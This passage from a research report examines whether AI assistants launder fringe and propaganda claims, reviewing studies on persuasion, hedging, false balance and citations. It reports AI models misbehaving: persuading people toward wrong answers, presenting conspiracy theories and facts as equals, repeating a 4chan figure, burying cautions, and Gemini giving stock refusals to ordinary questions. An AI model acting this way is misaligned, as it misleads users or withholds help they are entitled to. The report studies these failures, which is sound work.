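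Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders in both directions. The quiz takers didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI, so Claude's advantage must have come from its messages and not from a reputation for neutrality. They went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before they had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, and 60.5% afterwards. But people need to know the right answer already to become more wary in this way, which is unlikely when they ask about an obscure rumour.

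These experiments show that readers can't be relied on to notice when an assistant is wrong, but they didn't test whether an assistant makes a fringe claim more believable than its original source does. The researchers told the models to persuade, whereas an assistant that repeats a fringe claim by mistake has no such instruction. They also didn't compare the models' arguments with those on a conspiracy site.

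### Forgetting the source, remembering the claim

The credibility gain may also change with time. In what psychologists call the sleeper effect, people at first discount a message from a distrusted source, then give it more weight as they forget where it came from. Experiments have produced the effect only under certain conditions, such as when people read the message before learning that its source is unreliable.

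If it applies here, people who read the fringe site could come to believe the claim as much as people who read the assistant's answer. In the invented example, belief was 20 among people who read the Soviet weekly and 35 among those whose assistant hid the weekly's name. A month later both groups might be at 30, with no difference left between them. The assistant's answer would have done no less harm, but the original article would have done more than it first seemed to. Xu, Liu and Costello's teams all measured the effects of AI in the same session, so their results can't show whether this happens. To test for laundering, researchers would need to question people again some weeks later.

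Repetition also makes a claim more believable. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) traces the finding to a 1977 experiment in which students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements appearing every time. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Repetition can also increase ratings of how likeable or important something is, so part of the effect may not concern truth.

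This matters for assistants because people often ask about a rumour they have already seen, so an answer that repeats it gives them another exposure. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the AI summary repeated points from the results on the same page. Repetition alone might explain some of the summary's influence, but they didn't test this separately. The tests in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* used language models playing the part of social media users, so they can't establish how AI answers affect human readers.

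### Do askers end up more misled on average?

Even if assistants make the fringe claims they repeat more believable, people who ask about such claims could still end up better informed, because most answers debunk them. The overall effect depends on how often answers fail to debunk a claim and how much each kind of answer changes belief.

Suppose a failed answer raises belief in a fringe claim by R points and a debunk lowers it by L points. If f is the share of answers that fail and d is the share that debunk, the average change in belief is fR − dL, so askers become more misled on average only if R/L is greater than d/f. In NPR's test, about three-quarters of answers were debunks and a quarter were failures, which makes d/f about 3. A failure would therefore have to raise belief more than about three times as much as a debunk lowered it.

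The Demos audit of Russian propaganda gives a less certain result. According to Nilsson-Julien, 52% of answers rejected or debunked the claims, 16.6% served the propagandists' aims and 30.9% did not mention the source's status. If the answers in that last group are harmless, the threshold is 52/16.6, or about 3.1. It falls to about 1.6 if they do half as much harm as the answers that served the propagandists' aims, and to 52/47.5, or about 1.1, if they do equal harm.

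Costello and colleagues' figures put the actual ratio at roughly 0.4 to 1.4 for the models that argued as instructed. This is well below 3, so on NPR's figures assistants should leave askers less misled on average. On the Demos figures, if answers that say nothing about their source are harmful, some of the ratios are above the threshold and some are below it, so the result could go either way. How people interpret such answers therefore matters more than small differences in how often assistants endorse a claim outright.

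Recent rumours may be worse than these ratios suggest. Conversations about the Trump and Kirk shootings lowered belief by only about 7 points. If false answers about such events raised belief by 12 to 14 points, as GPT-4o's false answers did in the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, the ratio would be between 1.6 and 2. That is below 3, but at or above the Demos threshold even if silent answers do only half as much harm. The comparison is loose because the participants and the theories differed.

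An assistant's effect also depends on how likely readers think the claim is beforehand. Costello and colleagues' participants began unsure, so their belief could move far in either direction. A reader who gives a new false rumour a 10% chance of being true can lose at most 10 points from a debunk, but a convincing false answer could add 40. A product that debunked the rumour three-quarters of the time and gave the convincing false answer otherwise would raise such readers' belief by 2.5 points on average. However, NPR's failures include muddled answers, which may raise belief little or not at all.

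In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people's beliefs moved against the AI's position in 19.3% of trials, most often when they had misunderstood it. An average change includes these cases, but brief answers may cause more misunderstandings than the long conversations behind the figures in the table.

The calculation also compares asking an assistant with not asking at all, but many people would otherwise have looked elsewhere. In NPR's test, falsehoods went unchallenged less often in the assistants' answers than in pages of search results. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports trials in which 2,858 people researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, and both changes were almost the same size in the two groups.

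That is reassuring about ordinary use, but the topics were immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, which all have extensive reliable coverage. For a rumour that is a few hours old, a search engine might return the same unreliable pages that the assistant draws on, but with the site names visible. An assistant does the most harm to people who would never have heard the rumour without an AI summary, even if its answer is no more convincing than the original site.

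## What happens when an assistant hedges or presents both sides?

When a chat assistant starts an answer by expressing doubt, people are somewhat less likely to accept what it says, which can help them avoid its mistakes. The experiments that found this used answers in which the assistant expressed doubt about a fact. Researchers have hardly tested warnings about where a claim came from, or answers that treat a false claim as one side of a dispute, though these matter most to whether assistants lend authority to fringe claims.

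### Three kinds of hedge

Suppose a website called the Northport Courier reports that a batch of flu vaccine has put 40 people in hospital. The site is a month old and names no owner or reporters. No other outlet has found the story independently, and the local hospital says it has admitted nobody. An assistant could hedge the claim in three ways:

- "A batch of flu vaccine has reportedly put 40 people in hospital, but this is unconfirmed." This is doubt about the fact. The reader learns that the evidence is incomplete, but the same words would suit a true story that a good newspaper broke an hour ago.
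- "The only source for this is the Northport Courier, a month-old website that doesn't say who runs it." This is doubt about the source. The reader learns where the claim began and why that is a reason for caution, and can remember it when the site publishes something else.
- "Reports conflict. Some outlets say the vaccine put 40 people in hospital, while officials deny it." This is false balance. The reader comes away thinking that the evidence is divided, and "some outlets" has turned one anonymous site into several.

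Only the warning about the source shows readers where the claim came from, so only it prevents laundering as defined here. Expressing doubt about the fact may still lower belief in the claim, but it doesn't show readers who made it.

A hedge is informative only if an assistant uses it more often for false claims than for true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant adds "unconfirmed" to 80% of false breaking stories and 60% of true ones. A reader who thought a story equally likely to be true or false should, on seeing that label, put the chance that it is false at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. Suppose also that an anonymous new website is the only source for 60% of the false stories and 3% of the true ones. A reader who knew only that the story came from such a source, and hadn't seen the label, should put the chance at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.03), or 95%.

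### Where false balance turns up

FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Just Asking Questions*, tested how chatbots respond to a "casually curious" user who has heard a conspiracy theory from a friend or a politician and wants to know more. In late 2024 they asked seven chatbots (two versions each of ChatGPT and Grok, plus Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) between 5 and 15 scripted questions about each of nine theories. Five of the theories were old and thoroughly debunked, such as the claim that a secret government group spreads harmful chemicals in the atmosphere. The other four were about recent news, such as the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. Coders checked the answers for ten features, including "bothsidesing", which means presenting conspiratorial alternatives and verified information as equals.

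The chatbots in the audit usually identified conspiracy theories as such and countered them with facts. The main exception was the assassination of John F. Kennedy. FitzGerald writes in a summary of the audit that every chatbot presented both sides on Kennedy and readily speculated about the mafia or the CIA. No chatbot did so when asked about supposed Israeli involvement in the 9/11 attacks, not even Grok's "Fun Mode", which performed worst overall. The chatbots pushed back less on claims that Donald Trump had staged an attempt on his own life or rigged the 2024 election than on most of the older theories.

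FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies build safeguards topic by topic and pay special attention to racism and national trauma. That is plausible, but the chatbots' training data may also contain more debunking of 9/11 theories than of claims that were only weeks old.

Kennedy's death is also a difficult test of false balance. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that he was probably killed in a conspiracy, though it did not blame the CIA, and scientists later rejected the sound recording it had relied on. An answer that mentions this is reporting history. FitzGerald and colleagues object to a ChatGPT answer that raised the CIA theory in its first sentence, before naming Lee Harvey Oswald, and acknowledged only later that there was no concrete evidence for it. Each statement in such an answer can be true, so their objection is to the order and emphasis.

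Leading questions drew slightly better answers than neutral ones. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones, and were non-committal in 14% and 18% respectively. This is possibly because a question like "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" contains a definite error to correct, unlike "Who killed JFK?" The difference is small, though, and the coders agreed only moderately on which answers were non-committal. Other audits found that loaded questions drew worse answers.

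The audit measured what chatbots wrote, not what readers came to believe. The models it tested are now two years old, but later audits found similar wording, including the "conflicting reports" answers of April 2025 and some answers in the Demos test.

### Does balance win trust?

Answers that present several viewpoints may appeal to the people most inclined to believe fringe claims. For *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built Infobot, a chatbot that offered eight articles on climate change. Four took the mainstream view, two alleged a secret plot and two opposed climate "alarmism". Participants chose at least four articles, read Infobot's summaries and rated the chatbot.

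People with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted Infobot more than other people did, although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. In the first study, of 177 Americans, the strong believers' trust averaged 5.48 out of 7, compared with 4.39 among people with weak conspiracy beliefs. The two groups had similar views on whether humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the believers much. In a second study, of 58 people chosen for their views on climate conspiracies, the averages were almost the same as in the first, at 5.54 and 4.54.

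These results don't show that balance caused believers to trust the chatbot, because everyone used the same balanced one. Believers might have given equally high ratings to a chatbot that offered only mainstream articles. The questionnaires may also have created some of the difference in trust. The researchers measured both belief and trust by how strongly people agreed with statements, so someone who tends to agree with survey statements regardless of content would count as a strong believer and also report high trust.

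Dubey and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. In the first study, strong believers spent less time than the other group on three of the four mainstream articles, averaging 13 seconds compared with 30 on one of them. Offering both sides evidently doesn't ensure that people read both with equal care.

Infobot also kept its articles separate, each under its own headline, so an assistant's merged answer could make a fringe view look more respectable than Infobot did. Dubey saw a danger even with separate articles, saying in an interview for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints* (Dolan, 2026) that the feature that made Infobot appealing could, if applied carelessly, "end up legitimising misinformation". If balance does win trust, training an assistant to please as many users as possible may lead it to present both sides more often, including on questions that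 the evidence has settled.

### A caution in the sixth paragraph

One of the questions in NPR's July 2026 test was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI began by attributing the claim to the magazine *Le Point* and added, "Here's what's been reported." Its first caution came in the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", where it wrote that it had found no official French or Ukrainian confirmation of more than 20,000 illegal stays "in public reporting yet". It repeated the caution at the end.

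The caution was accurate, but it left out what readers most needed to know, which was that the story came from a video impersonating *Le Point*. Readers learned only that two governments hadn't confirmed the number. A respected magazine can break a true story without government confirmation, so a careful reader could have noticed the caveat and still believed the claim. The word "yet" also suggests that confirmation may be coming.

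The caveat's late placement made this worse, because anyone who stopped after a few paragraphs would have seen no expression of doubt. Wack, the persuasion researcher, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but he doubted that they excuse a company if users must "scroll through seven things repeating disinformation" to reach one. NPR did not count the answer as a debunk.

### What "I'm not sure" does to readers

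In an early experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and with an impersonal hedge for another, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, and all participants could look things up.

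| What people saw | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was correct | Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not measured |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

People agreed with the AI significantly less, and were significantly more accurate, when it hedged in the first person than when it never hedged. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these weren't statistically significant. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the results don't establish that the word "I" matters. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones, a wider gap than in the first-person group (73.4% and 79.5%). The clearest difference between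 the two versions was that first-person hedges made people less keen to use the AI, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedging seems to have helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. This brought their accuracy back to about the level of people who had no AI. Checking may help much less with a new rumour, because a search may find nothing better.

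A more informative hedge would vary with how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people across several experiments to estimate the chance that an AI's answer was correct. People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. If one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, people gave the right one the higher estimate about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

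Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in answers of different lengths. People's estimates followed the wording. Longer answers also made people more confident, but no better at spotting errors. The paragraphs of detail before Meta AI's caution may therefore have raised readers' confidence, which the caution then had to counteract.

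To estimate the benefit of honest hedging, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. The researchers selected this subset after collecting the ratings, so they didn't test a model that generated its own hedges. Forcing a model to hedge can also produce nonsense. When they told GPT-3.5 to sound unsure of a correct answer about two carts that collide and stick together, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions.

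### Scores, colours and labels

An interface can also show uncertainty separately from the answer's wording, but recent experiments give little reason to think this helps much. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

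The word shading increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram didn't change agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it clicked links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty information, and ran fewer web searches. None of the displays improved accuracy. The shading result contrasts with Li and Aral's finding that highlighting lowered trust, but their colours reflected the evidence for a statement, while the red shading showed how uncertain the model was about its choice of word.

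That second measure is poorly suited to fringe claims. A model that copies a sentence from a propaganda site may assign a very high probability to every word because the text is in its input, so the shading would leave a fabrication almost unmarked.

Warren, Eser and colleagues ran a much larger experiment for *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), showing 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a right or wrong chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The screenshot had either no indicator, a confidence label or percentage, source icons, or source icons plus a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". Four of the six researchers worked at Meta at the time.

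The indicators had small effects. People rated answers marked high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those marked low-confidence 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were almost identical to these, so labels unrelated to correctness influenced people about as much as correctness itself did. One low-confidence sentence about the drug read "not all the sources I checked agree", which resembles false balance. The researchers found no sign that such sentences affected perceived accuracy differently from plain labels.

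People may also misunderstand what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so no further check was needed. Stating the reason for doubt in words avoids much of this confusion.

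None of these four experiments compared a warning about a claim's source with doubt about the claim itself. People also had little reason to prefer either answer to most of the questions. Someone who wants the story about the vaccine to be true may respond differently to "I'm not sure" than someone who has no opinion.

### Do hedges track a model's real confidence?

Hedges reflect a model's confidence only roughly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question repeatedly and calculating the share of repeat answers that didn't contradict the sentence. A sentence contradicted by two of ten answers scores 0.8. The average score of all sentences containing "it is likely" is the model's usual confidence when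 it uses that phrase.

This method lets a model use words in its own way, so "perhaps" could indicate high confidence as long as the model always used it like that. Even so, the phrases were unreliable. GPT-5's confidence in a sentence differed from the phrase's usual value by 0.11 on average within one set of questions, but by 0.26 when Liu and Cohan applied values from one set to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all had similar values, so its choice of phrase conveyed little.

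Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Readers can probably learn more from whether a sentence is hedged than from whether the hedge is "likely" or "possibly".

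Better tracking would not solve the problem for fringe claims, because a model can be consistently wrong. OpenAI's o3 almost always repeated 4chan's figure in the SMeL Test when it had no other document. If asked again, it would mostly give the same figure, which Liu and Cohan's method would score as high confidence. In a data void, an assistant that perfectly reported its own confidence could therefore state a fabrication without hedging. To hedge appropriately, it would have to take into account who published the claim and whether anyone had independently confirmed it.

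### When hedging is right

An assistant should hedge on open questions. In the early 1980s, an assistant that ruled out a laboratory accident as the origin of HIV would have claimed more than anyone knew. Ruling out a claim is also premature in the first hours of a news story, when a true report may have only one source. False certainty also reduces trust in the assistant. After Warren and colleagues revealed the correct answers, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. The researchers conclude that cautious indicators may be safer, since confident errors damage trust the most.

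Another argument for hedging is that blunt denial drives believers away. FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that shutting down a line of questioning may be nearly as damaging as endorsing the theory, because the user may turn to conspiracist sources that take the question seriously. They didn't test this. In their audit, Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions and suggested a Google search.

Rebuttals that give reasons seem to reduce belief in fringe claims. Costello and colleagues' models lowered belief when they argued against a conspiracy theory. Their participants were unsure to begin with, but a news release in Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that in another experiment, conversations with an AI produced a large and lasting drop even among the firmest believers. It therefore seems unnecessary to give such people false balance to keep them talking. An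 assistant can be polite, take the question seriously and still say that the claim is false.

These were conversations, however, and a one-line denial in an AI search summary may not work as well. A short answer can at least include the strongest reason for the denial. FitzGerald and colleagues compare Perplexity's answers, the best in their audit, to the "truth sandwich" many fact-checkers use, which gives the facts, then the false claim, then the facts again.

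### Wording and placement

The evidence favours putting the assistant's judgement in the first sentence and the main reason for it next. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the hedges that changed people's answers came at the very start, and Steyvers and colleagues' finding about length is a reason not to open with several paragraphs of detail. The support is indirect because neither team compared an early caution with a late one.

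The case for naming the source rests more on reasoning than on experiments. A warning that names the source gives readers information that "unconfirmed" does not, and it reveals the origin that laundering depends on hiding. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment offers some support, because only its specific warnings about bias clearly reduced ChatGPT's influence, though the source in that case was ChatGPT itself.

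For the vaccine story, a good answer might begin, "There is no reliable evidence for this. The only source is the Northport Courier, a month-old, anonymously run website, and the hospital says it has admitted nobody." If the hospital had not yet commented, the first sentence should be "Nobody has confirmed this yet", followed by the same warning about the website. "Reports conflict" would be appropriate only if credible sources had investigated separately and reached different conclusions.

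Researchers could test this advice by giving people the same false story with one of the three kinds of hedge, placed either in the first sentence or in the sixth paragraph. With an unhedged version for comparison, that makes seven groups, or 2,800 people at 400 per group. The experiment should also include true stories from small, unfamiliar outlets, because a warning that protects readers from a month-old propaganda site could also make them dismiss an honest local paper that is just as new.

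## Do citations expose a weak source or lend it credit?

Citations could undo much of the credibility that an assistant lends to fringe claims, or add to it. A link can restore the source cues that an assistant's prose removes, so a reader can see that a claim came from a Pravda site and discount it. But a citation also suggests research, and a reader who never checks it may trust the answer more just because it is there. Experiments offer some support for both effects. Citations reassure many people who don't open them, and can help those who do if the cited pages are accurate.

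### Trust in a small numeral

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation was just a number that showed a web address when participants hovered over it. Some participants got valid citations, found by searching Google for the answer's text, while others got random citations taken from an earlier participant's question.

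Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five wasn't significant. The software looked for citations after the answers were written, so even the valid ones weren't used to write them.

Ding and colleagues' results are less clear than the claim in their abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". After adjustment for demographics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, but trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. Trust was therefore only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The researchers compared random citations directly with none only for answers whose citations people had checked, and found no significant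 difference.

It is also unclear why the random citations did worse than the valid ones. Participants could tell them apart only by moving the mouse over the numeral, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). If only the checked answers lost trust, each would have had to lose about 2.7 points to lower the average by 0.27. But the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, too high for a drop of that size. People who discovered an irrelevant citation might also have marked down the chatbot's later answers, but the researchers looked for this and didn't find it. Some of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the groups, since only 87 people saw random citations and 110 saw valid ones. The analysis also treated roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten.

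Participants checked a citation by hovering the mouse over it, which showed the page's address but not the page. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but they may have checked answers they already doubted, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust. The firmest result is that citation numbers made answers somewhat more trusted, even though few people inspected them. This fits Li and Aral's finding that broken or irrelevant links raised trust as much as good ones.

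### When people open the links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether links help people avoid an AI's mistakes. Its 308 participants saw difficult yes-or-no trivia questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

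| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, as citations should. But sources also made people more confident in their final answers when the AI was wrong. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources raised that confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

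Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even they did worse than a coin toss, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

The sources in this experiment were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. Someone who clicked on a link below a wrong answer could find a page that contradicted it, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled the AI for this reason. With laundering, the page makes the same false claim as the answer. A reader who checks the story about the flu vaccine will find the Northport Courier reporting what the assistant said it reported. Checking the source helps only if the reader notices that something is wrong with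 the site, and this experiment didn't test whether readers would.

Readers did notice some problems in the answer itself. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. This suggests a warning about a source may work better in the sentence people are already reading than behind a link.

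### Checking outside the laboratory

People click less in ordinary use than in experiments. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that Google users clicked a source inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits. Being watched probably also makes people click more. In a preliminary study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 16 people talked through their reasoning in front of a researcher and clicked on sources at a rate of 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

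People describe themselves as more diligent than this. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they verified chatbots' answers some, but not all, of the time, and reviewing the sources was among the most common methods. Both figures can be right, since someone who checks one answer in a hundred still verifies some of the time. One person the researchers interviewed described how a link can reassure someone without being opened, saying it makes it seem like the AI "actually went in and did research".

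To study how people respond to assistants' answers in real conversations, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, collected 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message. The conversations had been shared publicly or contributed with the users' agreement. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the answer contained a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Of those answers, 31.9% invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address.

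The true gap is probably smaller. The software that detected appeals to authority was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small check, which would reduce the ratio from 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The saved conversations had also lost some of the links that users saw. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's saved answers contained a web address, although Perplexity is built around showing its sources. Even so, phrases such as "experts say" were common and gave readers nothing to look up. The phrase "some researchers" in the imaginary answer about AIDS is another example.

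Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. That is higher than the clicking figures suggest, but it includes complaints about any kind of mistake, such as a technical fix that didn't work. Those who asked for support were also relying on the assistant to check its own claim, and an assistant that has found only one fringe site may repeat the claim when asked "Are you sure?" The records don't show whether anyone clicked a link or searched elsewhere.

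Users were more likely to question or dispute answers that invoked an authority or included web addresses, which counts against the idea that citations simply make people less critical. But contentious subjects may attract both citations and arguments, so this doesn't show that citations made anyone more sceptical.

### Do the cited pages support the answer?

A citation to a good source can also mislead if the page doesn't contain what the assistant attributes to it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches, about half of them on sport, and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages.

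The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. Of all claims, 7.0% didn't appear on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were ones the cited pages disagreed about. The researchers couldn't read most social media and video pages. If those pages supported all the failed claims in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some of the other failures were weather forecasts that had changed by the time the software read the page.

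*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found a much worse record on health questions. The researchers put 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check (plausible range 45% to 69%). Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

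Health claims had the best support of any topic in the study by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, at 94.8%, so the subject doesn't explain the difference. Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were harder and that they used a different program to check the answers. They also judged whole statements against the pages cited for them. Xu's team split answers into single facts and accepted support from any page the overview cited, which is an easier test to pass. A reader who follows the link beside a sentence is checking it more like Agnoli's team did.

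Citations were a poor guide to the quality of the health advice. Overviews without sources earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness under doctors' marking schemes, and those with sources earned 39.2%. This may be because Google's model writes some answers largely from its training and then finds pages to cite, but the researchers couldn't test this.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, an earlier benchmark from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 on excerpts from 200 news articles. The tools had to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited URLs that led to error pages.

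This isn't comparable with the 11% for AI Overviews, because tracing a quotation to its source is a different task from summarising pages already found, and the tools tested are now old. The study's finding that the tools sometimes cited copies of an article instead of the original still matters for laundering. ChatGPT, for example, linked to a copy of a *USA Today* story on Yahoo News. This is harmless when the original is reputable, but if a respectable site has copied a fringe story, citing the copy would show the reader the respectable site's name instead of the original source's.

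Audits of this kind can't detect laundering on their own, because an assistant that accurately summarises a propaganda article and links to it would get a perfect score. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the credibility of an overview's sources was largely unrelated to whether they supported its claims, so improving one wouldn't necessarily improve the other.

### What different citations tell the reader

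Citations vary in how much they reveal to someone who doesn't click, as the story about the flu vaccine illustrates.

| Form | In the vaccine story | What a reader learns without clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Bare numeral | A small "1" after the claim | That some source exists |
| Link or source card | The article's title and the site's name, beside or below the answer | What the site calls itself |
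| Outlet named in the sentence | "The Northport Courier reports that..." | Who is making the claim |
| Outlet named, with a note on who controls it | "The Northport Courier, a month-old website that doesn't say who runs it, reports that..." | Who is making the claim, and a reason for caution |

Ding and colleagues tested bare numerals, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested clickable links. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) tested source cards, which show a page's title, site and a short extract. They asked 394 Americans to research a contested question with a chatbot, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. One group saw no sources. The others saw the cards in a list they had to open, in a pop-up over each citation, at the foot of each answer or in a sidebar.

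People moved the mouse over the cards about 25 times on average when the cards were always visible, and about four or five times when they were hidden. Some of those movements may have been accidental, since visible cards take up more of the screen. In every design, people clicked through to a source less than once on average. They clicked least with the pop-ups (0.32 times), perhaps because the preview seemed to be enough. If so, readers get most of their information about a source from the preview.

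The sidebar also increased people's agreement with the proposition they were researching, compared with showing no sources. This is weak evidence that visible citations persuade, because the result only just reached significance and was one of a dozen comparisons between designs on knowledge, interest and agreement. The design had little clear effect on how credible people found the chatbot.

None of these experiments tested the effect of naming an outlet in the sentence or noting who controls it. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, came closer to testing whether information about sources improves judgement. They asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better. Some people saw explanations of the answers' sources, factual basis or coverage of the subject, and others saw none. The explanations steered people towards the better answer,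 though clarity and prior knowledge also swayed them. But picking the better answer is a different task from judging an outlet's honesty.

Citing only an outlet's name could easily backfire, because the outlet can choose one that sounds respectable, as the Foundation to Battle Injustice and the Kalamazoo Beacon did. In such cases, readers need a note on who controls the outlet to judge the source.

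Assistants may not be able to reliably note when a source is aligned with a state. Siskind reports that FDD's researchers gave several models a list of the outlets cited in their audit and asked which were state-aligned. Claude missed Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, and named Cuba's state news agency, which wasn't on the list. Such omissions could mislead readers who have come to expect warnings and assume that an outlet without one is independent.

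### Does following the links make things worse?

Siskind argues that checking citations can backfire because the linked articles often contain more extreme or biased material than the answer. A reader who follows the usual advice to verify an AI's claims would then see more propaganda than one who doesn't.

The memo's main example is weak. When asked which parts of Gaza were under Israeli military control, ChatGPT replied that "more than 50%" of the territory was. It linked to an Al Jazeera article headlined "Israel has turned 70% of Gaza into no-go zones, in maps" and to a page from PNGO Portal, a Palestinian site, that put the figure at 81%. Siskind treats the gap between the answer and these figures as evidence of slant. But the 81% also includes areas under displacement orders, and troops don't necessarily control a no-go zone. Both figures are also compatible with "more than 50%". The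 example shows that the answer matched its sources loosely, which is a fault but a different one from slant. The memo doesn't report how often the linked pages were more extreme than the answers.

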